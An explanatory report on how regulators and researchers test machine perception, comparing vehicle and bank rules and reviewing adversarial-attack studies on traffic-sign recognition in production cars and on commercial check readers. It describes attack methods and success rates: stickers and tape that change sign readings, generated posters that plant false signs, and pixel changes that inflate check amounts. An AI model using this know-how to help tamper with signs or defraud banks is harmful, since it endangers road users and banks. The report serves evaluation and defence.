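American law favors fixed tests. Federal vehicle safety standards must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and manufacturers certify their own cars instead of applying for approval. A federal appeals court held in 1972 that an objective test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions. A federal standard could not easily require a convincing safety case, although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests that NHTSA could require safety case documents through another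 type of regulation.

NHTSA plans to develop tests under rulemaking 2127-AM99. According to the federal regulatory agenda, the agency would identify "behavioral competencies", things that an automated car must be able to do, and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would also address where each system may drive and how it is supposed to operate there. NHTSA would choose measures to predict safety for each competency and to track it afterwards.

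A competency test for stop signs might have a car approach an intersection at 35 mph in low sun and require it to stop before the line. It would test the cameras, tracker, map, planning software and brakes together, so the result would show how the car acts when a detection is doubtful. The tester could repeat the run with the sign partly hidden or with stickers on it. The test also works on an end-to-end system because it measures where the car stops, not which label it produced.

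Repeatability is harder to achieve with a learned driving system than with brakes, because small differences in light or position can change what the car does. If a car stops correctly in 90% of runs, two single-run tests would give different results 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If each test required ten correct runs in a row, the car would pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and two tests would give different results about 45% of the time. Results are repeatable only for cars that almost always succeed or almost always fail, so NHTSA would have to account for this when setting the number of runs and the pass mark.

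The first public notice on the competency tests was due in October 2026 and appears not to have come out by early December. NHTSA proposed new equipment rules for automated vehicles in late October (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*), but these are separate from the tests. The overdue notice would only ask for comments. NHTSA would then have to publish a proposal, take more comments and issue a final rule. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

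NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on a way to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving, and named perception as one of the core functions of automated driving. Six years later, the United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The proposed chapters cover both safety cases and behavioral competencies, so the agency may end up using both safety cases and fixed tests.

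The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, contain performance requirements and tests. Because the systems are so complex, the rules also require the manufacturer to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. A 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, kept technical specifications that authorities assess and added others for automated valet parking.

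### A pass mark for reading speed limits

The European Union already sets a fixed performance level for reading speed limit signs. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the driver the current speed limit and gives a warning, or gently reduces power, when the car exceeds it. The EU has required ISA in every new type of car since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. A 2021 regulation requires manufacturers to show in a road test that the system determines the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven.

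The test shows that regulators can set a pass mark for sign reading. It measures the information the driver receives, so the system may use a camera, a digital map or both. A car with a weak camera can pass if its map is good. This is sensible for a system meant to inform the driver, but a pass does not show how well the classifier performs on its own.

Measuring by distance also hides some of the most dangerous errors. On a 100-kilometer drive, the system can be wrong for 10 kilometers and still pass. Missing a 300-meter low-speed zone outside a school lowers its score by only 0.3 percentage points. A similar test for stop signs would have to count signs, because a stop sign has no length.

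A 90% pass mark is tolerable because the driver can see the signs, override the system and switch it off. A driverless car that missed one stop sign in ten would be unacceptable. The test also uses ordinary signs on ordinary roads, so it reveals little about deliberate attacks. If regulators copied it for automated driving, they would need to set a much stricter threshold, require separate results for difficult conditions, and decide whether to include altered signs.

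### How bank supervisors treat a check reader

American bank supervisors have no fixed accuracy test for check readers. Two of them, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance in 2011 on "model risk", the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that a bank misuses. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A check reader that turns an image into an amount and a confidence score fits this definition reasonably well, although the regulators wrote the guidance mainly for credit, pricing and risk models.

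The guidance centers on validation by people who did not build the model and do not depend on its use. They need the expertise to criticize it and enough influence to get problems fixed. Validation has three parts. Reviewers first examine whether the design makes sense and whether the developer tested it properly. The bank then monitors the model in use and compares the model's outputs with actual results, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis.

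For a check reader, monitoring would include the reject rate. If it jumps after an update to the bank's phone app, the images may have changed. Under the guidance, banks should also track how often people override a model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs work. For a check reader, banks can count how often clerks correct the amounts.

Outcomes analysis is hard for checks because a bank learns about many misreadings only when a customer complains. If the software misreads 120 of 10,000 accepted checks and customers report only half of those errors, the bank will measure an error rate of 0.6% instead of 1.2%. Customers are also less likely to report errors in their favor. A bank can avoid this bias by having clerks read a random sample of accepted checks without seeing the software's answer.

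Banks remain responsible for models they buy. A vendor should provide evidence of how it developed and tested its product, but it may keep design details secret. The bank then has to rely more on its own tests, such as running the product on the bank's checks and comparing the results with those of another reader. The bank should also have a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the product.

The 2011 guidance tells banks to test models across a range of inputs, including conditions outside ordinary expectations, and to find out where the models become unreliable. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or deliberately manipulated inputs. A validator could use the guidance as a reason to flip pixels or add stray pen strokes, but an examiner could not cite a specific sentence against a bank that tested only ordinary checks. Regulators have since moved to lighten the demands on banks, starting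 with smaller ones, so the 2011 text is best read as the fullest account of what supervisors have expected.

As with a safety case, the bank chooses the tests and has to defend its choice to an examiner. The complaint about subjective review applies here too, but less strongly, because banks collect thousands of checkable outcomes a day. A clerk can also reread a doubtful check, while a carmaker cannot run a car through the same intersection again to see whether it should have stopped.

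### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is unusual among these rules because it names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no minimum for robust accuracy, and the words "where appropriate" leave unclear how much protection a given product needs.

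Most of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, do not bind carmakers directly, because the Act lets vehicle approval laws keep their own procedures. The Act amended those laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Under this route, carmakers will have to deal with adversarial examples only if the Commission adds a suitable requirement to vehicle law.

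Article 15 does not cover check reading, because the only financial uses the Act lists as high-risk are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Other rules govern the security and reliability of European banks' computer systems.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates on which Article 15 starts to apply. For the listed high-risk uses, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as elevators, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law has entered into force, according to a headline on the page that carries ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The delay changes little for sign classifiers and check readers, because neither date applies to them directly.

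### ISO/IEC 24029 and the choice of method

A company that has to show robustness can use ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international documents on assessing neural networks. The first part, a technical report from 2021, divides assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of test inputs, as the graded tests of blur and rain do. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgment, and include trials in realistic conditions.

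The second part, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The first step is to specify the region of inputs and the property to prove. One property is stability, which for a classifier corresponds to local robustness. Another is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input does.

The series covers how to make and report a robustness claim, but not how robust a product should be. Two companies could both follow it correctly, with one proving robustness to changes of a single gray level and the other to realistic shadows. Both sides of the dispute over approval can therefore use it. A manufacturer can cite the result as evidence in a safety case, and a regulator that wants a fixed test can adopt the method and add its own region and pass mark.

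### Who must show what

| Rule | Who must show it | What they must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Makers of automated vehicles | Sound safety management, a safety case, credible tests and monitoring | Approval authority | Before approval and throughout use; expected to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Makers of vehicles with electronic control units | Cybersecurity management, risk assessment and tests of protective measures | Approval authority | Now, in countries that apply it; certificate renewed at least every three years |
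| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Makers of those vehicles | Performance in tests, plus documents showing no unreasonable risk | Approval authority | Now, before approval |
| EU speed assistance rules | Makers of new cars | Correct speed limit for at least 90% of the test distance | Approval authority | Now, before approval |
| US competency tests (planned) | Makers of automated vehicles | Competencies in objective, repeatable tests, still to be defined | Probably self-certification, with NHTSA enforcing the rule | No date; first notice overdue since October 2026 |
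| US model risk guidance of 2011 | Banks, including those that buy their models | Independent validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis | Bank examiners | Before use and periodically afterwards |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI; not carmakers directly, and not for check reading | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and protection against attacks | Market surveillance authorities and, for some products, an independent assessor | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
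| UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 | Companies that choose them or accept them in a contract | Whatever the chosen standard requires | Assessors or customers | No legal deadline |

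## Whether fooling a sign classifier makes a car miss the sign

A car that misreads a sign in one frame captures many more frames before it reaches the intersection. Since 2017, researchers have argued about whether these extra frames make altered signs harmless. In the largest test on production cars, most published attacks failed, but two fooled one car every time.

### The moving-camera argument

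In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a moving camera defeats such attacks. An altered pattern looks different at each distance, so they expected it to fool a detector only over a short stretch of road. A majority vote over the frames would then give the right answer. At 20 frames per second and 30 mph, a camera records about 45 frames in the last 30 meters before a sign, and an attack that works over 5 of those meters affects only seven or eight of them.

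The researchers printed clean and altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, roughly like viewing a full-size sign from a few meters away. At 0.5 meters, the YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those with the most effective alteration. At 1.5 meters, it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference. The researchers then attached larger printed signs, still smaller than a real one, to an actual stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windshield. In one case, YOLO labeled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames, but it labeled the sign correctly in all the others.

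The paper tests were weaker evidence than the title suggests. At 1.5 meters, YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an attack had little room to reduce detection further. One alteration, designed to fool a classifier, reduced detection more at the longer distance, from 30% to 7%. None of the attacks was designed to work at several distances, and Lu and colleagues asked whether such an attack was possible.

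Athalye answered within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). He showed that enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% could make a classifier recognize the cat again. He then optimized one picture over many random sizes, and it fooled the classifier at all of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) extended the method to solid objects seen from many angles. But both papers tested classifiers, not detectors.

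In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos from that year's sticker experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The sticker experiment used close crops of the signs, whereas a detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position and size within the box keep changing. Lu and colleagues thought this would disrupt most attacks, and they saw no evidence yet that a physical sign could fool a detector.

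Two months later, three of the same four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), produced that evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They fooled both detectors with printed signs, although it took large changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then designed an attack to keep the score for "stop sign" low in every box the detector considers. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed their altered signs in 72.5% of frames when a poster covered the sign and in 63.5% when they used stickers. At either rate, a majority vote across frames would miss the sign. Faster R-CNN, which the attack was not designed for, missed the poster in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

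Physical signs can therefore fool detectors from a range of viewpoints. However, the 2018 attack worked only up to about 30 feet (9 meters), and a car that had detected the sign from farther away would already have a record of it. The researchers left tests on moving vehicles to others. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

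### A misread speed limit on a production car

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack that changed how a production car drove. The security company's researchers began with stop signs but switched to speed limit signs because cars of the time didn't brake for stop signs. They used their own classifier to design stickers for the signs, then tested the altered signs on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye cameras. The camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers until only a short strip of black tape on the "3" remained, and the camera still read 85. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

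Drivers of these cars could set cruise control to the detected speed limit. When the researchers did this after the camera had misread the sign, the car began accelerating toward 85 mph, and the driver braked long before it reached that speed. The car had detected the sign but given it the wrong label.

*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's reply that the same change could fool a person and that the company had designed the camera to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving. The first point is partly persuasive, because tape that changes the shape of a digit resembles ordinary damage to a sign. But 85 mph limits are extremely rare in the United States, so a comparison with a map would have caught the error. Steve Povolny of McAfee thought a real attack "quite improbable" until cars became truly autonomous. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor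 at Duke University, saw the result as a reason to give autonomous cars a "vision test".

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Neither company announced plans to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such signs correctly. McAfee could not reproduce the error on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, although it called its testing very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars in early 2020 did not appear to read signs at all.

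Other researchers have attacked production cars in different ways. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, mentions false lane markings that led Tesla's Autopilot toward oncoming traffic and a translucent patch that researchers tested on a Model X. Results from one make of car may not apply to others, so a comparison across brands was needed.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

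Wang and colleagues made that comparison in their 2024 study of commercial sign recognition, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they don't say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

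One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits, and one recognized both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tried three published hiding attacks on each pair:

- RP2, the attack that Eykholt and colleagues adapted to detectors in 2018
- SIB, from 2019
- FTE, from 2022, which had already fooled one unnamed production car

The researchers designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested the resulting attacks on the cars. Five pairs, three attacks and two substitute models give 30 combinations.

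The attacks' designers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the designers' advice and tested them in the original setups. The rebuilt RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases, compared with 63.5% in its original paper, SIB in 84.5% compared with 60.5%, and FTE in 98.7% compared with 98.8%. The results on the cars are therefore unlikely to be due to poor copies of the attacks.

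The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a driver approached a stop sign or a 25 mph sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 meters away. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car failed to display the sign before passing it. These cars display a speed limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the limit did not appear then. Without an attack, every car displayed the right sign in all three runs.

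| Attack | Success when transferred to other research models, in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. Both successes hid the stop sign from the car that could read both kinds of sign, but no attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. Success on research models was a poor guide to success on a car, since the attack with the best published results never worked and the one with the worst did.

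The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are only roughly comparable, because the first counts combinations on cars and the second averages results on research models. Three runs is also a very small sample. If an attack fails in all three, we can rule out only success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands. The researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and other models may use different cameras or software.

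Even so, the results show that stickers usually don't transfer to a production car but can work reliably when they do. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers but could not explain why one car was so vulnerable, because they had no access to its software.

### How memory changes the odds

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues discovered spatial memorization, a design in which a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, although an ordinary tracker typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds.

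Memory makes hiding attacks harder, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect and store a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance must work at all ten:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance needs to work just once:

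1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The attack that looks nine times weaker in a single frame is almost twice as likely to succeed overall.

The paper's system-level measures apply this reasoning to test results. Let d be the distance over which a detector can find a clean sign, v the car's speed, and t the time the car needs to store a detection. The car then has d/(vt) chances. Testers divide the distance into n equal sections and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. The measures are

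hiding: product over all sections of fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

appearing: 1 − product over all sections of (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

If an attack always works in one of two sections and never in the other, its average success rate is 50%. The system-level success rate is 0% for a hiding attack and 100% for an appearing attack.

These formulas treat the chances as independent, but the same sticker in the same light is likely to have a similar effect from one second to the next. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, the hiding attack above would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real rates probably lie between these figures and the ones for independent chances.

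The formulas also suggest that the slow test speed made the attacks less likely to succeed. If a car can detect a sign from 40 meters and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances to do so at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. A hiding attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign for the whole approach about 15% of the time at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. Some attacks that failed on the parking roof might therefore work on a road.

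Differences between the detectors must also have mattered, because memory doesn't explain all the results. The car that did not store signs still displayed the stop sign in all 18 runs with an attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did store signs.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on research models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. In the table, "known model" means the attacker had full access to the detector, and "other models" is the average over six detectors the attack was not designed for.

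| Attack | Known model, average over frames | Known model, system level | Other models, average over frames | Other models, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB also has an appearing version, whose system-level success rates were 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on the others. A tester who looked only at the averages over frames would have judged the hiding version more effective.

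### Detection that comes too late

The system-level measure also has a weakness, because it counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any distance, even one too short for braking. For example, SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3, the model it was designed for, in every frame beyond 20 meters and in 99.2% of frames at 15 to 20 meters. The rate was 82.0% at 10 to 15 meters, 56.6% at 5 to 10 meters and 84.6% at 0 to 5 meters.

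At 30 mph, with a storage time of 0.2 seconds, the hiding formula gives the attack an overall success rate of about 17%, so the car would usually detect the sign at some point. But hard braking from that speed takes about 15 meters. If only detections beyond 15 meters count, the attack succeeds about 98% of the time, so the car would almost never detect the sign in time to stop at the line.

Distance alone doesn't explain these misses. In the team's 2023 test, YOLO v3 detected a clean stop sign in every frame out to 20 meters. The calculation describes a research model under attack by someone with full access to it, so it is weak evidence of how often production cars would fail. But it shows that a test for stop signs should record where the car first detects the sign or, better, where it stops. A car that displayed the stop sign only one meter before the line would have received a perfect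 score in the display test on the parking roof.

### False signs from an image generator

If memory helps appearing attacks, false signs should work better on production cars than stickers that hide real signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, but did not test hiding attacks for comparison. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but are labeled as a particular sign by a detector. Someone could display such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

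The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimeters square and filmed them from up to 30 meters away, at several angles and in different light. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while the false 5 km/h sign worked in more than 96% of frames in all conditions. The pictures also fooled detectors they were not designed for. Across six such models, the false stop sign's average success rate ranged from 64% to 100%.

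Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times in each scenario. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "children crossing" warning. They appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one detection could not count twice.

The effect on driving was tested only in simulation. The simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, while three older attacks never made it stop. Those attacks worked only at short range, which left the car too little time to react.

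The pictures looked more suspicious than a real advertisement. Of the 121 people the researchers surveyed, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life. The researchers read the results off the dashboard, so the tests don't show that either production car would have braked.

The two studies used different attacks, cars and signs, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. But it fits the prediction that false signs are the easier attack. Some research still tests classifiers by themselves, which can't show what a car would do. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, photographed altered signs printed on A4 paper, some from only half a meter away.

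### Sign reading with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question, and answers in words. Because it has learned from a wide variety of pictures and text, it might be harder to fool than a network trained only on signs. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on German signs, giving each the instruction "Identify this traffic sign."

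Without extra training, the models' accuracies were between 1% and 31%. After training on signs, they correctly identified between 88% and 99% of clean images. The researchers then tested them on images with shadows designed to cause errors. The table compares two of the six models with two ordinary networks.

| Model | Clean signs | Signs with shadows | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small (ordinary network) | 96.2% | 23.1% | 73.1 |
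| YOLOv5 classifier (ordinary network) | 94.9% | 55.8% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-7B (vision-language) | 95.9% | 80.1% | 15.8 |
| NVILA-8B (vision-language) | 99.0% | 86.0% | 13.0 |

All six vision-language models lost between 8.6 and 15.8 points, much less than the ordinary networks. But the researchers had not designed the shadows to fool these models, and an attack designed for a model usually does more damage than one designed for another. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) presents an attack on vision-language models for driving, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines how attacks carry over from one design to another. Misleading words placed in the scene may also fool a model that reads text.

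Processing speed is another obstacle. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-center processor, and a car at 30 mph travels about 11 meters in that time. The newer NVILA took 80 milliseconds, or about one meter of travel, but the computers in cars are less powerful.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé avoid this delay in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by using a vision-language model only during training. The model describes each kind of sign, and an ordinary classifier learns to match its image features to the descriptions. The car then runs only the classifier. On German signs with shadows, this raised the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, from 61.4% to 73.9%, and it also improved accuracy on clean signs. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadows fell instead,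 which suggests that the content of the descriptions mattered.

They also put printed patches on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four networks with the new training read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for the same networks with ordinary training. The longest distance was 4.6 meters, and a car would need to start reacting from much farther away. As in the 2025 study, the attacks were designed against other models. The researchers left testing against attackers with direct access to the network for future work.

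### When one network maps images to driving

An end-to-end system may never produce a sign label to attack or to score. Instead of maximizing the error in a label, an attack on a stop sign would look for

max over δ in S of the car's speed at the stop line

where δ is again the change to the sign and S the set of changes the attacker can make. A robust system keeps this speed at or near zero.

Testers could still add a small classifier that reads the sign from the network's internal values, but its errors might not match the car's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes 1,000 approaches to altered stop signs. The added classifier mislabels the sign in 300 of them, and the car fails to stop in 30 of those. The car also fails to stop in 20 of the 700 approaches where the classifier labels the sign correctly. The classifier's error rate is 30%, and the car's is 5%.

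The car may stop despite a wrong label because the network also responds to the painted line, the layout of the intersection or crossing traffic. It may also fail to stop when the label is correct, because it has learned to follow the vehicle ahead. In this example, 20 of the 50 failures would remain even if the developer corrected every label. The added classifier still helps engineers distinguish failures to recognize the sign from failures to act on it.

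A vision-language model that drives has the same problem. It may answer a question about the sign correctly and still set the wrong speed, so testers have to check its driving as well as its answers.

Recorded video can't adequately replace driving in these tests. If the car slows down, its camera captures the sign for longer and from different positions than in the recording, which may give the car another chance to respond. Testers therefore need a track, or a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves.

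Testers also cannot assume that an end-to-end network remembers signs, because memory depends on the network's design and training. They could adapt the experiment by Wang and colleagues by showing the car a stop sign for one second, hiding it as a passing truck might, and recording whether the car still stops at the line.

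## Whether a misread check amount costs a bank money

If software reads a check amount too high, the bank loses money only when the error passes its other controls and the depositor withdraws the extra sum before anyone corrects it. Only one published experiment, from 2020, has tested an attack on the commercial software that banks use.

### The 2020 attack on commercial readers

Balkanski and colleagues licensed check-reading software from companies that supply most of the major American banks. The banks used it for mobile deposits, in which a customer photographs a check with a phone. All six researchers worked at Robust Intelligence, which sold security products for AI systems and so had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

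Because the software flags a check when its two readers disagree, the researchers had to make both readers return the same wrong amount. They succeeded on 19 of 111 checks, or 17.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 25%. They don't say how they chose the checks or how many suppliers' products they tested, so the rate for any one bank's software could lie outside that range.

The software read a $401 check as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both amounts. It also read $562 as $862, $72 as $92, and $2 as $3. In about three-quarters of the successful attacks, both readers gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. The paper's figure is 76.5%, which doesn't match any whole number of checks out of 19. The table gives the averages for these high-confidence cases.

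| Reader | Pixels changed | Queries to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Words | 14.85 | 8,757 |

About 27 changed pixels are hard to notice in an image 1,000 pixels wide. However, 50% confidence is a low threshold for accepting a payment. In the earlier example, where a clerk's review costs 10 cents and an error costs $10, the bank accepts only readings above 99% confidence. Such a bank might have sent even the $401 check to a clerk. The researchers don't report how many of their attacks would have passed at that threshold.

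Balkanski and colleagues also had access that a thief would normally lack. Their method used the software's confidence scores and more than 10,000 queries per check, which their license allowed them to make. A depositor doesn't see those scores, and a bank would notice thousands of deposits of the same check. A thief would need a copy of the software or an attack that transfers from other check-reading software, and Song and Shmatikov named transfer as a limitation of their own attack on text recognition. Balkanski and colleagues altered image files and report no real deposits, so their success rate applies only to the reading software, not to the bank's later controls.

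Nobody appears to have published a later attack test on commercial check readers, and the suppliers may have improved or replaced theirs since 2020, so the 17.1% figure is weak evidence about the software in use today. The closest recent work, *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025), covers models that read forms and receipts. Its attacks lowered the models' F1 score (which combines the share of correct fields that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right) by up to 29.18%.

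### What the second reader is worth

A second reader is very good at catching ordinary errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader misreads 2% of checks and that a wrong reading is equally likely to be any of 50 plausible amounts. If the readers' errors are independent, the chance that both output the same wrong amount is

0.02 × 0.02 × 1/50 = 0.000008

or one check in 125,000. The second reader has reduced undetected errors by a factor of 2,500.

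Real errors aren't fully independent, because a dark or blurred photograph makes both amounts harder to read. Suppose one image in 100 is so poor that each reader misreads it half the time. These images cause a quarter of each reader's errors, and the two readers agree on a wrong amount about once in 18,000 checks. That is still rare, but seven times the rate for independent errors.

An attacker can push both readers toward the same amount instead of waiting for two errors to coincide. If attacks on the two readers succeeded independently and equally often, a joint success rate of 17.1% would mean that each attack succeeded about 41% of the time, since 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17. The second reader would then have reduced the attacker's success rate by a factor of only 2.4.

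The true benefit of a second reader may be larger. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked their own network, which read only digit amounts from a Uruguayan bank's checks, and succeeded almost every time. The drop from nearly 100% to 17% is almost sixfold. But that network was a research model, and a commercial digit reader might have resisted the attacks better even without a second reader. The researchers call the commercial systems "substantially harder to fool" because they classify the two amounts independently.

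The attacker also has fewer amounts to choose from. A wrong amount has to be among the possible amounts from both readers, and the software reports only the most probable ones. This may explain why the published examples change one digit without adding or removing any. The increase was $300 on the $401 check but only $1 on the $2 check.

### One model for both amounts

The cross-check is much less useful if a single model reads both amounts and lets one influence the other. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) studied this problem at the bank BNY. They tested two vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on public images of checks whose amounts in digits and words differ, so a correct reading would give two different figures.

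GPT-4.1 returned the same figure for both amounts on 9.7% of 124 such checks, and Claude did so on 4.0%. On 598 Indian checks from two other collections, the rates were between 4% and 6%. The researchers then blacked out the digits on the 124 checks, left the words visible, and asked for both amounts. GPT-4.1 returned matching figures on 71.0% of these checks and Claude on 52.4%.

The models had probably filled in the missing digits from the words. Choi and colleagues note that agreement alone doesn't prove copying. In a larger set of 243 checks, though, some with only one recorded amount, hiding the words instead of the digits produced agreement only about 6% of the time. If a model does copy the words, the bank will still pay the legally correct amount, because the words prevail over the digits. But the bank won't be warned that the two amounts differ, which can be a sign of fraud.

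Showing the models less of the check sometimes helped. In the larger set, when a model read the digits from a tight crop and the words from the full image, the two figures agreed in at most 1.6% of cases. Cropping the words and leaving the digits in the full image raised agreement to 15% or 16%. A bank that uses one model for both amounts therefore can't assume that separate requests make the readings independent.

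The models' confidence scores didn't reveal the problem either. When the two figures agreed, GPT-4.1 gave its reading of the digits an average confidence of 95 out of 100, compared with 84 for all 243 checks. Accepting only readings with a confidence of at least 90 lowered its accuracy on the digits from 67.9% to 63.5%. The same cutoff raised a conventional text-recognition product's accuracy from 92.2% to 98.6%, but rejected 42% of the checks. All these accuracies come from checks with mismatched or missing amounts, which are unusual, so they don't show how the models would perform on a normal day's deposits.

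*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock, is a better guide to ordinary misreadings. It tested several systems on 750 computer-generated checks, with no attacker. On the numeric amount, the F1 score was 0.874 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.970 for GPT-5 and 0.994 for GPT-4.1 combined with conventional text recognition. A score of 0.97 means roughly three amounts in 100 were wrong or missing. That would be too many for unattended use, but the test gave the models no way to reject a doubtful check. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

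### From a wrong reading to a wrong payment

Guidance from five federal agencies (OCC, 2016) lists poor image capture among the reasons a bank may credit the wrong amount. An accidental error can go in either direction, and an honest depositor has no reason to empty the account before the bank corrects it. An attacker wants the amount to be too high and will try to withdraw the difference quickly. The bank's controls therefore work better against accidents than against attacks.

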